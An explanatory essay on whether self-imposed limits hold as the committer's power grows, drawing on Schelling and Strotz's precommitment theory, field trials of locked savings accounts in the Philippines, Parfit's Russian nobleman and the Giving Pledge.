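# Whether self-imposed limits survive growth in the power they restrain

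## What makes a self-imposed limit hold

A self-imposed limit is a restriction that a person, government or company places on its own later choices. A saver might lock money away until a fixed date, a founder might pledge most of a fortune not yet made, or a king might agree to raise no tax without a parliament's consent. Those who accept such limits often expect to be richer or stronger by the time the limit matters. A limit that is very easy to respect today may then conflict with something they badly want.

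Economists and game theorists (game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose) hold that a self-imposed limit lasts as long as breaking it would leave the committer worse off than keeping it. This is hard to arrange in advance because the committer will later have more means of getting out. They call the attempt precommitment, which means acting now to remove a later option, or make it less attractive, because one expects to want it. The lock, penalty, contract or law that binds the committer is called the commitment device.

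### Two papers of 1956

Two American economists, working separately on problems that look unrelated, arrived at the idea that people can benefit from making one of their own options worse. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) asked which side gives way when both would rather settle than walk away. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who hopes to get it for $16,000, and the seller knows he would pay more. If the buyer merely says he won't, the seller has little reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying, so a seller who knows about the bet does best to accept $16,000.

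The bet works because the $5,000 forfeit is larger than anything the buyer could gain by breaking his word, which is at most $4,000. Schelling does not change the numbers, but if the house were worth $30,000 to the buyer, the seller could hold out for nearly $25,000 and the buyer would pay both the price and the forfeit. A fixed forfeit therefore stops working once the buyer can gain more than that amount by breaking his word.

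Schelling's essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which applied the argument to nuclear deterrence. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, the background paper for the 2005 economics prize, states that such tactics work if the commitment is irreversible or can be undone only at a great loss, and that commitments that are easy to reverse win few concessions. A general meets this condition by burning the bridges behind his own troops, and a politician who makes a public promise meets it to the extent that breaking the promise would be embarrassing.

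In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Robert Strotz (1956) studied a person who faces no adversary and has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a number of years. At date τ, the person chooses the consumption path that maximizes the sum of λ(t − τ) × u(t) over all dates t, where u(t) is the satisfaction from consumption at date t and λ is a weight that depends only on how far away that date is. Strotz asked whether the person, if free to reconsider later, would still want the original plan, assuming nothing unexpected had happened in the meantime.

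In general the answer is no. The old plan and the new one agree only if the weight shrinks by the same percentage with each further year, so that λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. In that case 1958 counts for the same fraction of 1957 whether one looks from 1956 or from 1957. Take instead a person who gives the present a weight of 1, next year 0.6 and the year after 0.54. Seen from 1956, consumption in 1958 counts 90% as much as consumption in 1957, and the person plans to save accordingly. When 1957 becomes the present, 1958 counts only 60% as much, and the savings go. Economists call this time inconsistency: the plan that is best today is not the one the same person will prefer when the time comes to act. (The weights in the example lean toward whatever is immediate, the common form of it known as present bias.)

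People who do not notice the pattern in themselves become, in Strotz's word, spendthrifts. Those who do notice have two strategies. They can precommit, by closing off options or by contriving a penalty for their later selves. Or they can practise what Strotz called consistent planning, giving up the ideal plan for the best one they will actually follow. Strotz himself chose to take his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, and gave up the interest. Precommitment works because people can't get out of it later. Strotz expected them to regret it and try, since otherwise the binding would have had no purpose.

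Growth in power can cause the same reversal even if the committer weighs the future as it always has. A company may care about the same things in ten years and still find that it would now gain by breaking a promise, because it could take much more.

Schelling returned to the subject a quarter of a century later, taking up Strotz's problem of how to bind one's own later self. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) describes asking for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late film. He would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. He observed that people manage themselves much as they would manage somebody else. They also enlist friends, who may then have to decide whether to keep a promise to the earlier self after the later self has released them from it.

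### The mast and the crew

Strotz opened his paper with lines from the *Odyssey*, and the episode has become the standard illustration of precommitment. In the English translation on Perseus, Tufts University's online classical library, Circe has warned Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song no passing sailor can resist. Ulysses wants to hear the song and still escape. He orders his men to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs for release, then plugs their ears with wax. When the singing starts, he frowns at them to set him free, but two of them tie him tighter. They release him once the ship is out of earshot.

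Ulysses is warned about the Sirens, so he can act while he still wants to resist them, and the rope then keeps him from going to them. But the rope would do little if he could order its removal. The crew decide when to untie him, and they wear wax in their ears because hearing the song would give them the same reason to steer for the island. Many real devices have only a binding, but this one also has a foreseen temptation and other people who do not share that temptation and decide when to remove the binding.

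The story of Ulysses and the Sirens is an easy case in one respect, because he is no stronger when the ship reaches them than he was when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. Someone who sets a limit on their own power while that power keeps growing is more like a captain who pulls harder on the rope every hour, or who can offer the crew more and more to cut him loose.

### Credibility and the kidnapper

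If the committer wants something in return for a limit, such as a loan, a settlement or an ally, other people must believe beforehand that the limit will survive. A promise or threat is credible if carrying it out will be in the committer's interest when the time comes. One can check this by backward induction, which means working out what the last person to act will do, then what the person before them will do knowing that, and so on back to the present.

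The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Schelling's analysis with inspiring Reinhard Selten's subgame perfection, which formalized it. In an ordinary equilibrium, each player's strategy has to be the best reply to the others' only along the course the game actually takes, so players can rely on threats and promises that nobody would carry out. Selten required the strategies to remain best replies from every point in the game onward, including points the players never reach, which rules out many empty threats and promises.

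A commitment problem arises when a party would gain now from having its promise believed, but others foresee that it will later gain from breaking it. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, provided the prisoner does not then inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but once free he can go to the police and has good reason to. The kidnapper foresees this and keeps him, though both would prefer release with silence. The prisoner's sincerity doesn't help, because he would have to keep the promise after his release, when his incentives have changed.

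Schelling's unpleasant solution is for the prisoner to give the kidnapper a secret that could be used against him after his release. If the prisoner has ever done something that would expose him to blackmail, he can confess it. If he has not, he can do such a thing now, while the kidnapper watches.

Limits on growing power generally face the same difficulty as a kidnapper's deal with his prisoner. The prisoner makes a promise in exchange for his freedom, but that freedom is what will let him break it. A bargain between a rising state and a declining one can have this problem too.

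Most commitment problems have more ordinary solutions. Schelling points out that the legal right to be sued gives corporations the power to make a promise, since nobody lends to a borrower who is beyond the reach of the courts. Where no court will act, the prospect of future business may be enough to make an agreement hold. Many agreements last, he writes, only because both sides see that cheating would destroy later opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. Dividing an exchange into small steps also helps. Two donors who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same may both be afraid to go first. If they alternate small contributions, neither ever has more than one instalment at risk. This works less well when the stakes grow quickly, because if each step is twice the size of the one before, the last is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

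### Setting the gain against the cost

A simple inequality captures the comparison. It is an illustration, and neither Schelling nor Strotz offers it as a theorem. Let p stand for the committer's power, in whatever unit suits the case: money, territory, votes. Let G(p) be what the committer would gain at that level of power by breaking the limit. Let C(p) be the cost of undoing it, meaning everything the committer loses by breaking or repealing the limit, including penalties, delay, lost trust and the price of other people's consent. The limit holds while

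G(p) ≤ C(p).

Both sides of the inequality are expectations, as the committer will judge them at the time, so a fine of 10 that a court would impose only half the time counts as roughly 5. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) divides the formal work on partial commitment into models in which people can revise an earlier choice, at a cost or at certain times, and models in which they can only rule out some of their actions. The inequality belongs with the models of costly revision.

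Suppose power starts at 10 and doubles every year, and the gain from breaking the limit is always a tenth of power. The table compares that gain with three different costs of undoing the limit. The first is fixed at 5, and the second is always 12% of power. The third starts at 5 and halves each year because the committer uses its growing power to buy off the people who would enforce the limit.

| Year | Power | Gain from breaking | Fixed cost | Cost at 12% of power | Cost that halves yearly |
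|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 80 | 8 | 5 | 9.6 | 0.63 |

With the fixed penalty of 5, the limit holds in years 0 to 2 and fails in year 3, when the gain reaches 8. Doubling the penalty to 10 delays the failure to year 4, and raising it tenfold, to 50, delays it only to year 6. While power keeps doubling, the penalty must also double for each extra year of restraint.

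A penalty set at 12% of power stays above the gain from a breach throughout. In year 0, however, it is only 1.2, compared with 5 for the other device, so a committer who picked the larger initial penalty would choose the device that fails. The proportional penalty works because the gain stays at 10% of power. If greater power opened up new uses and the gain rose to 13%, the limit would fail at any level of power.

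The halving cost fails in year 2, and Schelling's bet on the house already shows the mechanism. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000. The third party collects nothing if the house sells at that price, so almost any offer is better than refusing. The $5,000 penalty then shrinks to whatever the third party will accept to cancel. Schelling distinguishes between a real cost, such as a burnt bridge, and a transfer, which can be renegotiated with whoever receives it. He suggests betting with many people, so that getting them all to cancel is expensive, or dealing with a firm whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A committer that is growing has more and more to offer such enforcers, and may end up employing them or choosing their successors.

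A lender who can see the whole fixed-cost column in year 0 will rely on the limit for any loan repaid by the end of year 2 and give it no weight after that. She may lend for two years but refuse to lend for five, or charge for the longer loan as if the limit did not exist. A sincere committer may still be unable to convince her of a five-year promise, even when both would profit from one. If the committer also foresees year 3, it can promise only the two years it will deliver, as Strotz's consistent planner does. Or it can act now to raise the cost of undoing the limit, while it still wants her money more than its later freedom.

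Her confidence in the first two years assumes that the 5 is an outside penalty, such as a court would impose. Suppose the 5 is instead the value of being trusted in later years, and everybody knows that trust will end in year 3. Then the committer has no later trust to lose in year 2, and the limit fails a year early. But if everybody expects that, the committer has nothing to lose in year 1 either, and the limit fails from the start. Reputation therefore can't hold the limit in place when the date of the final breach is certain. It works better when nobody is quite sure whether or when the committer will outgrow the limit.

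One can fairly object that the inequality is close to empty, because it is always possible to say after a limit has survived that breaking it would have meant a heavy loss. The test has content only if the likely loss can be identified beforehand from the rules and circumstances, which show who could undo the limit, whose agreement they needed, and what they stood to lose. Even then, the estimates are rough. Schelling himself thought that neither party to a commitment can usually tell how strong it is.

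### How limits fail

Many self-imposed limits are unilateral, meaning that the committer can relax them without anyone else's consent. Relaxing them brings no penalty or delay, so what the committer stands to lose is mostly trust.

Schelling calls the pledge of one's reputation a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one. It requires an audience that can see both the promise and the outcome, and future dealings that a breach would spoil. Growth can strengthen the pledge, since a firm with a million customers has more to lose from a public breach than a firm with a hundred. But growth can also weaken it if the firm becomes its customers' only supplier, because they then have nowhere else to go.

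The wording of a limit matters more when the party that sets it also judges whether it applies. An escape clause is a condition, written in advance, under which the limit stops applying. Such a clause may weaken the limit only a little if a court decides whether the condition has been met, but it can nullify the limit if the party bound by it decides. Schelling warned that any loophole visible to the other side weakens a commitment, and that a party in retreat will look for a reinterpretation that makes the retreat seem consistent with what it said before. A party that writes, interprets and amends its own limit can describe a repeal as an update, and it loses less trust to the extent that people accept the description. Schelling borrows from the journalist Walter Lippmann the image of a jeweller's plate-glass window, which anyone can break but not without an uproar. A unilateral limit likewise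 protects about as well as the prospect of an uproar deters the party from breaking it.

A limit can also fail without anybody breaking it. A rising limit goes up with the power it restrains, by formula or by repeated revision. Suppose the committer in the table promises to use no more than 20 units of power, then each year resets the ceiling to twice whatever power it has. The ceiling goes from 20 to 40, 80 and 160. The committer always complies, but the ceiling never stops it from doing anything. This limit still satisfies the inequality, because the committer gains nothing by breaking a ceiling higher than anything it could do, and a gain of zero can't exceed what it would lose by breaking the limit.

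A limit that rises with the power it restrains can still work, depending on what it was meant to prevent. For example, a rule that a ruler may spend at most a tenth of the national income caps the ruler's share however rich the country becomes. But if people fear what the money can buy, the rule protects them less as the country grows, because the ruler can spend eight times as much once income has grown eightfold.

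Schelling's remarks on numbers help explain why ceilings drift. He says it is hard to imagine a really firm commitment to a wage of $2.07½, since there is no reason why it should not be $2.02¼. A principle, such as matching the cost of living, is easier to commit to. Once a ceiling has moved, the old figure is no longer special, and neither is the new one. Schelling also observes that someone whose only possible punishment is a large one can advance by small steps, none dramatic enough to trigger it. A committer that raises its own ceiling a little every year can avoid provoking its critics in the same way, and will usually find this easier than an open breach.

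### Survival and merit

A limit that lasts may still have been a mistake. Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often. His explanation was that they do not know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they will give something up to keep their options open. Schelling adds that people who judge self-imposed limits are rarely impartial. He is always awake when he writes about getting up in the morning, so his account leaves out the view of the self that would rather stay in bed.

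Bizzotto and colleagues formalize the worry by studying a leader who moves first, in view of a rival, but can commit only to a range of actions. Their example is a fishing company whose competitors can count the boats it sends out and so learn the most it could catch, but not how much it plans to catch. If the available ranges are unbroken intervals that do not overlap, the leader does at least as well as in the worst outcome without commitment. With other sets of ranges, it can end up worse off than if it could not commit at all, even though every party keeps strictly to the range it chose.

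Survival also doesn't show that a limit restrained anyone. Whoever set the limit may never have wanted to do what it forbids, or may have lacked the means. Crediting the limit requires some idea of what they would have done without it, which is usually the hardest fact to establish. A breach is an equally poor guide to whether the limit was worth having. For example, the limit with the fixed cost fails in year 3, but the lender who relied on it for two years got her money back.

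## Savings accounts that lock out their owner

It is usually hard to know what those who limit themselves would have done without the limit. Savings accounts are an exception, because a bank can offer a locked account to randomly chosen customers and compare them with customers who weren't offered one. The trials below involved small sums and lasted a year or less, but they come closer than anything else to measuring the effect of a lock.

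### The saver who plans to wait

Economists usually describe the temptation to withdraw with the beta-delta model, which David Laibson popularized in the 1990s. At date t, a person values present and future satisfaction as

U = u(t) + β × [δ × u(t+1) + δ² × u(t+2) + …].

Delta (δ) represents ordinary patience, the constant yearly discount that on Strotz's account never makes a person change a plan. Beta (β) is an extra discount on everything that is not immediate, and a person whose β is below 1 has present bias. The weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.54 in the discussion of Strotz correspond to a β of two thirds and a δ of 0.9.

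Suppose a saver has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1, and values money in proportion to the amount. Next January she can withdraw 100 from her account or leave it for another year and collect 150. Both dates are now in the future, so she halves both amounts, compares 50 with 75, and plans to wait. When January comes, the 100 counts in full while the 150 still counts as 75, so she withdraws.

Withdrawing is worth 25 more to her than waiting, which is a quarter of the balance. A penalty of 25% cancels that advantage exactly, whatever the balance. A fixed fee of 50 is harsher at first but stops working once the balance passes 200. (The table assumes that she leaves the money alone when the two choices are worth the same to her.)

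| Balance | Value of waiting | Withdrawing, no penalty | Withdrawing, 25% penalty | Withdrawing, fee of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| 400 | 300 | 400 | 300 | 350 |

US retirement accounts carry a proportional penalty of this kind. Owners who withdraw before the age of 59½ generally lose 10% of what they take out, on top of any income tax. *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that for every dollar they contributed, households younger than 55 in 2010 withdrew 20 cents early with a penalty and another 21 cents under exemptions from it. A 10% penalty would not stop the saver in the example from withdrawing either, though some of the real savers presumably had good reasons to take their money.

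### A bank that keeps the key

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports the best-known trial of a locked account, conducted on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The researchers worked with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank, and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. They assigned about half to receive an offer of a new locked account named SEED. Marketers visited another quarter to encourage saving in ordinary accounts, using the same script up to the point of the offer. The last quarter served as a control group and received no marketing visit.

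SEED paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary account, so its only attraction was the lock. The client chose either a month or an amount of money as the goal and could not change it afterwards. Until the client reached the goal, the bank refused withdrawals. It made exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but the client had to produce a hospital bill, a death certificate or papers from a local official. After six months nobody had used these exceptions. Most clients also paid a small fee for a locked box to save in at home. Only the bank had the key, but the box was easy to break.

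The bank thus enforced the client's own limit, as Ulysses's crew did when they kept him tied to the mast. Ashraf and colleagues noticed that a client whose goal was a set amount could get around the limit by borrowing the missing sum from a friend for five minutes, showing the bank that she had reached the goal, and withdrawing everything. They found no sign that anyone did this, but it gets easier as a saver's credit improves.

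Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer, including those who declined it, than in the control group. That difference was about 81% of what the offer group had held before, but the estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10% level. Compared with clients whom marketers only encouraged to save, the average gain was 288 pesos, which could easily be due to chance.

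A few large balances can swing an average, so Ashraf and colleagues also counted how many people raised their savings by more than 20%. People offered a lock were 6.4 percentage points more likely to do so than those who only received a visit encouraging them to save, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The lock therefore seems to have helped a minority save more than a visit alone would have. After a year, half the accounts still held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos, and only six of the 62 clients who had set a target amount had reached it.

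Strotz expected people to regret the limits they set on themselves and try to escape them. Yet clients rolled over the savings in 109 of the 110 accounts whose goal date arrived during the year. Some must have wanted the lock to continue, though others may not have bothered to collect a very small balance.

Later work on the trial suggests that the lock may have protected some women's savings from their husbands as much as from their own impulses. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, which implemented the study, reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on durable goods, such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances, when the bank offered them the account. The original data do not settle the matter. Married women were no more likely than single women to open an account, but most single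 women in the Philippines live with relatives who may also ask for money.

### Savers who misjudge themselves

People will accept a lock against their own impulses only if they expect to be tempted. Economists call savers sophisticated if they know the strength of their own present bias, β, and naive if they believe they have none. Ashraf and colleagues tested for this bias by asking clients to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27% were more patient about the distant choice than the near one. Women who answered this way were 16 percentage points more likely to open an account than other women, although this result, too, is significant only at the 10% level. The difference among men was small and uncertain. The researchers suggest that women, who usually manage the household's money in the region, have more chances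 to notice the problem and more reason to fix it.

Many people are in between. They know they have a weakness but not how large it is. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, shows why this can be worse than not noticing the weakness at all. The model needs one more number, β̂ (beta-hat), the β that people expect their later selves to have.

Suppose the saver with 100 in her account has a β of 0.5 but expects it to be 0.6. She predicts that in January the 150 will feel like 90, so she signs up for a 10% penalty, which looks sufficient. In January the 150 feels like 75, and withdrawing gives her 90 after the penalty, so she withdraws and ends up 10 poorer than if she had signed nothing. If she had expected a β of 0.51, she would have chosen a penalty of 23.5%, which also fails and costs her more. A completely naive saver would have turned the contract down, lost the return, and paid no penalty.

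A saver could choose a larger penalty to be safe, but if she fell ill or lost her job, she would pay it for nothing. People in John's model therefore pick the smallest penalty they think will work. Those who know they are very easily tempted may decide that even the smallest effective penalty is not worth the risk, and not sign up. The contract then attracts people who believe a small penalty will work.

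John tested this with another bank on Mindanao and 913 people, nearly all women who ran their household's budget. Everyone received a visit, help drawing up a savings plan and the offer of a free ordinary account. The bank then offered half of them a contract to deposit a fixed amount every week or fortnight. Clients who fell three instalments behind paid a penalty to charity. They chose the amount themselves, with a minimum of 150 pesos, or 250 for larger savings goals. The bank offered a quarter of the sample a withdrawal lock instead, on the same terms as SEED.

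About 27% of the people offered the instalment contract accepted it, and the offer had raised average savings by 429 pesos by the date of their savings goal, about four months later. The withdrawal lock raised average savings by 148 pesos, almost exactly the same monthly gain that Ashraf and colleagues had found. But 63 of the 114 people who signed the instalment contract (55%) defaulted, and 31 of them lost everything they had paid in. About 80% of signers had chosen the lowest penalty the bank allowed.

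Bad luck can't explain most of these defaults. About 3% of people had an emergency such as illness or job loss in a given week, but 31% of signers paid nothing after their opening deposit. The pattern of who signed also fits the model. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were the most likely to sign up and then default. Those who reported strong temptation tended to decline the contract, and when they signed, they chose higher penalties.

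This is decent but not conclusive evidence that many savers chose limits too weak to restrain them. Women with little say at home also defaulted more often, perhaps because weekly saving caused quarrels they hadn't foreseen. More importantly, John did not assign penalties at random, so nobody knows whether a 600-peso penalty would have stopped the people who defaulted despite a 150-peso one.

In many of the other trials that John reviews, most people who accept a commitment device also fail to follow through. For example, 66% of Philippine smokers who staked their savings on passing a nicotine test failed it. The clearest exception is a trial in which data-entry workers met their targets 97% of the time. The workers set themselves cautious targets, and the experimenters had fixed the penalty at half the day's earnings.

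Some people who sign up may have no use for the limit. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered gym members some contracts that rewarded them only for coming more often and others that rewarded them only for coming less often. About half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. A self-control problem can't explain wanting both, so part of the demand for commitment must be error. The number of people who accept a limit is therefore a poor measure of how many foresaw a temptation.

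### How strict a lock people want

When Beshears and colleagues varied the strictness of a locked savings account, people put more money into the stricter versions. In the first of two online experiments, 495 American adults received between $50 and $500 to divide between a freely accessible account and a locked one, both paying 22% interest. Participants chose the date on which the lock would end, and the experimenters randomly assigned the rule for earlier withdrawals. Participants put 39% of the money into the locked account when early withdrawal carried a 10% penalty, 45% when the penalty was 20%, and 56% when early withdrawal was prohibited. The difference between 39% and 45% could be due to chance. In the second experiment, with 550 other people, some participants could use two locked accounts at once. They put 34% of their money into the one that prohibited early withdrawal and 16%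 into the one with a 10% penalty.

A sophisticated saver has good reason to choose this way. If she expects to withdraw early despite the penalty, the locked account will just cost her money, so she puts in only as much as she thinks the penalty can protect. A total ban removes that risk. The two sets of results are compatible, because John's clients had to find new money every week and could end up paying a penalty, whereas these participants were dividing a windfall and could never pay a penalty under the ban. But when the locked account paid 23% interest, it drew about 60% of the money whatever the penalty, probably because the extra interest also attracted people who saw no need for a lock and were put off by a strict one.

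The second experiment also tested an escape clause. One group's locked account banned early withdrawals except in a financial emergency, and the owner alone decided whether there was one. To get the money, owners had to type a sentence attesting to the emergency, but the website accepted any text. This account received 45% of the money, compared with 54% for an account that banned all early withdrawals.

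To test whether the locks worked, the researchers gave some participants the division they had asked for and put everyone else's money into the free account. Under the total ban or the 10% penalty, people who got their lock kept substantially more money in the accounts than people who didn't. The lock with an emergency clause made no marked difference. Green Bank's contract also had an emergency clause, but the bank decided whether it applied and required a hospital bill. The two trials differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a clause that only the saver interprets seems to have left very little of the limit.

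### When getting richer helps

In the example with the fixed fee, a growing balance defeats the limit. *Poverty and Self-Control* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 2015) reaches a different result for people who rely only on their own discipline. In its model, low wealth can undermine self-control and trap people in poverty, while people who start out rich enough can keep accumulating wealth indefinitely.

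The argument starts from the psychologist George Ainslie's idea of a personal rule, such as never eating dessert. A dieter keeps to the rule because she expects one dessert today to lead to many more. A saver with a large fortune likewise has a strong reason not to lapse, because she could squander a great deal once her discipline broke down. A saver who is already close to her borrowing limit has little more to lose, so she lapses.

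Bernheim and colleagues' 2013 working paper gives the result in more detail. It applies to people with moderate present bias, because very patient people can save whatever wealth they start with, while very impatient people never can. Below a certain level of wealth, no personal rule can stop moderately biased people from running down their savings. Above a second, higher level, some rule lets them accumulate without limit. In the model, people have the same tastes at every level of wealth, so the poor are no more easily tempted than the rich, and the difference comes entirely from the limit on borrowing.

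Having more to lose is only part of the explanation, because the saver must also believe the threatened relapse would happen. In a numerical example with a β of 0.4, there are levels of wealth at which having slightly more makes the worst believable relapse milder, so the penalty for a lapse temporarily falls as wealth rises. The economists had to prove that the general pattern holds despite these reversals. They also have to assume that the saver faces no known last period, because a personal rule, like a reputation, would unravel backward from it.

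In this case, the loss from a breach, C(p), outgrows the gain, G(p). This makes it the best argument against expecting growth to weaken every limit. But the argument holds only if the committer suffers from its own later indiscipline and believes that one lapse will lead to others, so it doesn't apply to a rich saver who is confident she can lapse just once.

The field trials offer little support for the theory so far, though none was designed to test it. The theory implies that poor people should want outside locks most, because their own rules don't work. Richer people should avoid locks, because protecting their money from a relapse makes them fear a relapse less, which weakens their personal rules. Among the women in the SEED trial, those with middle incomes were the most likely to open an account, and John found no link between income and accepting either product. However, income is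 only a rough measure of wealth.

### Savers who cannot change the bank

The largest SEED balances were around 10,000 pesos, or $200, too little to influence a bank. The experimenters varied the penalty and the interest rate, and John also measured how well people knew themselves, but in every trial the institution enforcing the lock stayed independent of the saver. The trials therefore can't show what a saver would do if she became rich enough to buy the bank or choose its manager. The beta-delta model suggests that she would be tempted to rewrite the contract for the same reason that she is tempted to withdraw, and by then she could do so easily.

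Government authorities sometimes change the rules of such accounts, which no saver could do alone. US employers used to have to verify that a worker was in financial hardship before releasing retirement savings early. Beshears and colleagues note that in 2017 the tax authority began to let employers rely on the worker's own statement. This made early withdrawal easier for many savers at once.

The SEED trial contains one small instance of influence over a bank. Staff had instructions to refuse the account to everyone in the control group, but one person in that group opened one anyway. Ashraf and colleagues dropped this client from the analysis because the client's family owned the bank.

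## Promises to give away wealth made before it arrives

Unlike the savers in the bank trials, someone who promises to give away a fortune they don't yet have will be rich enough to look for a way out when the promise falls due.

### A deed and a veto

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he begs her to agree. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) quotes the request in full. The young man tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and regard the husband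 who asks for her consent as only "his corrupted later self".

The document takes effect automatically, so he won't need to feel generous on the day he inherits. If he could revoke it alone, the man he is afraid of becoming could undo it, so he gives his wife a veto over revocation. He also asks her to promise not to give in, because a wife might normally consent to what her husband wants. She is a weaker guard than Ulysses' crew in one respect, because she will presumably live on the estates too if she gives in.

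In middle age he asks her to revoke the document, and she refuses. Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it, but Parfit thinks the man asking her may not be the man she promised. On Parfit's account, a person's identity over time consists in overlapping psychological connections, such as memories and character traits. When these connections become weak enough, it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self, and a promise is owed to the self who received it. The wife gave her word to the young socialist, who is no longer there to release her, much as if he had died.

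Beck accepts this view of promises for the sake of argument and replies that it undermines the young man's position as well. If promises belong to selves, one self can't bind another by promising. But the young man is trying to do this, since the land will belong to his later self. The wife will also have changed in twenty years. If she has become a new self, she never made the promise, yet she is still the wife whose consent the document requires. If she has changed only in part, so has he, and he keeps some right to release her. Beck adds that if the husband's change of ideals amounts to his death, she is now his widow and her consent no longer counts.

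These objections weaken Parfit's theory more than the young man's plan. The legal document transfers the land whether or not the older man feels any duty to his younger self. The philosophical question is whether his wife ought to refuse to let him revoke it. But since only she can stop him, the peasants lose the land if Beck's argument persuades her.

The young man also assumes that any later change of mind would be corruption. But he might change his mind because he has learned something, for instance that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year, and his wife's promise makes no exception for that.

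### Leaving the Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise publicly to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Nobody enforces this moral commitment, so it is a unilateral limit that depends mainly on the signer's concern for their reputation.

Some signers have begun to test that protection. *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows* (Shibu, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the investor Peter Thiel has privately urged about a dozen signers to withdraw. Thiel told the paper that most of those he had spoken to regretted signing. The letter of Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the Pledge's website in 2024 without public explanation. In 2025 Larry Ellison, a founder of the software company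 Oracle, announced that he was "amending" his pledge and would fund his own research institute and for-profit ventures that the Pledge doesn't cover. Schelling expected a party backing away from a commitment to reinterpret it in this sort of way.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *لماذا تخلى مليارديرات «تعهُّد العطاء» عن خطة لوارن بافيت للتبرع بمعظم ثرواتهم؟* (2026), an Arabic account of a CNN report from December, records one or more withdrawals from the Giving Pledge and one amendment. That is very few among more than 250 signers, and all of these changes predate 2026. But a count of withdrawals will miss most changes of heart, because a signer who regrets the promise can stay on the list and not give. The drop in recruitment is clearer. The Pledge gained 96 signers in its first two years and only four in the first eleven months of 2026.

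Armstrong has since said on a podcast that he thinks many charities have a negative effect on the world. He may sincerely believe that keeping the promise would do harm, whereas a saver who breaks into her own savings can't make that excuse. In *Good Riddance to the 'Giving Pledge'*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) welcomes the departures, treats the pledge as a matter of image, and suggests that some billionaires may be putting their money into their companies or politics instead.

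It is also unclear how much the promise changes what people give. The financier George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge but has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune (Lake 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). Some signers would probably have given just as much without a pledge.

### When a fortune outgrows the giving

A donor can also fall short while still believing in the promise. According to the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), 57 American individuals, couples or families signed the pledge in 2010. Among those still living, only Laura and John Arnold have given away half their wealth. They have given about $4.76 billion and have $2.93 billion left. Of the 57 signers, 32 are still billionaires, and 29 of these are richer than when they signed. The combined wealth of the 32 has risen by 283%, or 166% after inflation.

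The institute is a progressive think tank that wants higher taxes on wealth. Its 283% figure makes its case look slightly stronger because it leaves out seven signers who dropped below a billion dollars, largely by giving so much away. Still, the figure implies that the 32 gained almost three quarters of their current wealth after making their promise.

The institute divides what a signer has given by the sum of those gifts and the signer's present wealth. Suppose a woman signs when she has $10 billion. At the start of each year she gives away 5% of her fortune, and the rest grows by 10%. After 15 years she has given $10.4 billion, more than everything she owned when she signed. But she still has $19.4 billion, so by the institute's measure she has given only 35%. She would not reach half until year 53. If her investments returned 12%, she would never reach it, because each year's net increase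 in her fortune would exceed that year's gift.

She could fairly answer that she promised half of $10 billion and has given twice that. Whether she has kept her word depends on whether the promise covers the fortune she had at the time or the one she made later.

Buffett's record looks similar. He was worth $44 billion in 2006, when he announced he would give nearly all of it away, according to WSOC-TV's *Warren Buffett's philanthropy set a new bar for the ultrawealthy*. By his death in December 2026 he had given away more than $76 billion, according to The Standard's *How Warren Buffett made philanthropy the billionaire endgame*. He left more than $156 billion, which his three children are to give away by the end of 2034. By the institute's measure, he had given away about a third.

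Yet Buffett did not break his pledge, which was to give more than 99% of his wealth "during my lifetime or at death". Most living signers may likewise still leave the money in their wills, so the institute's count of the living shows how slowly they have given, not whether they have defaulted.

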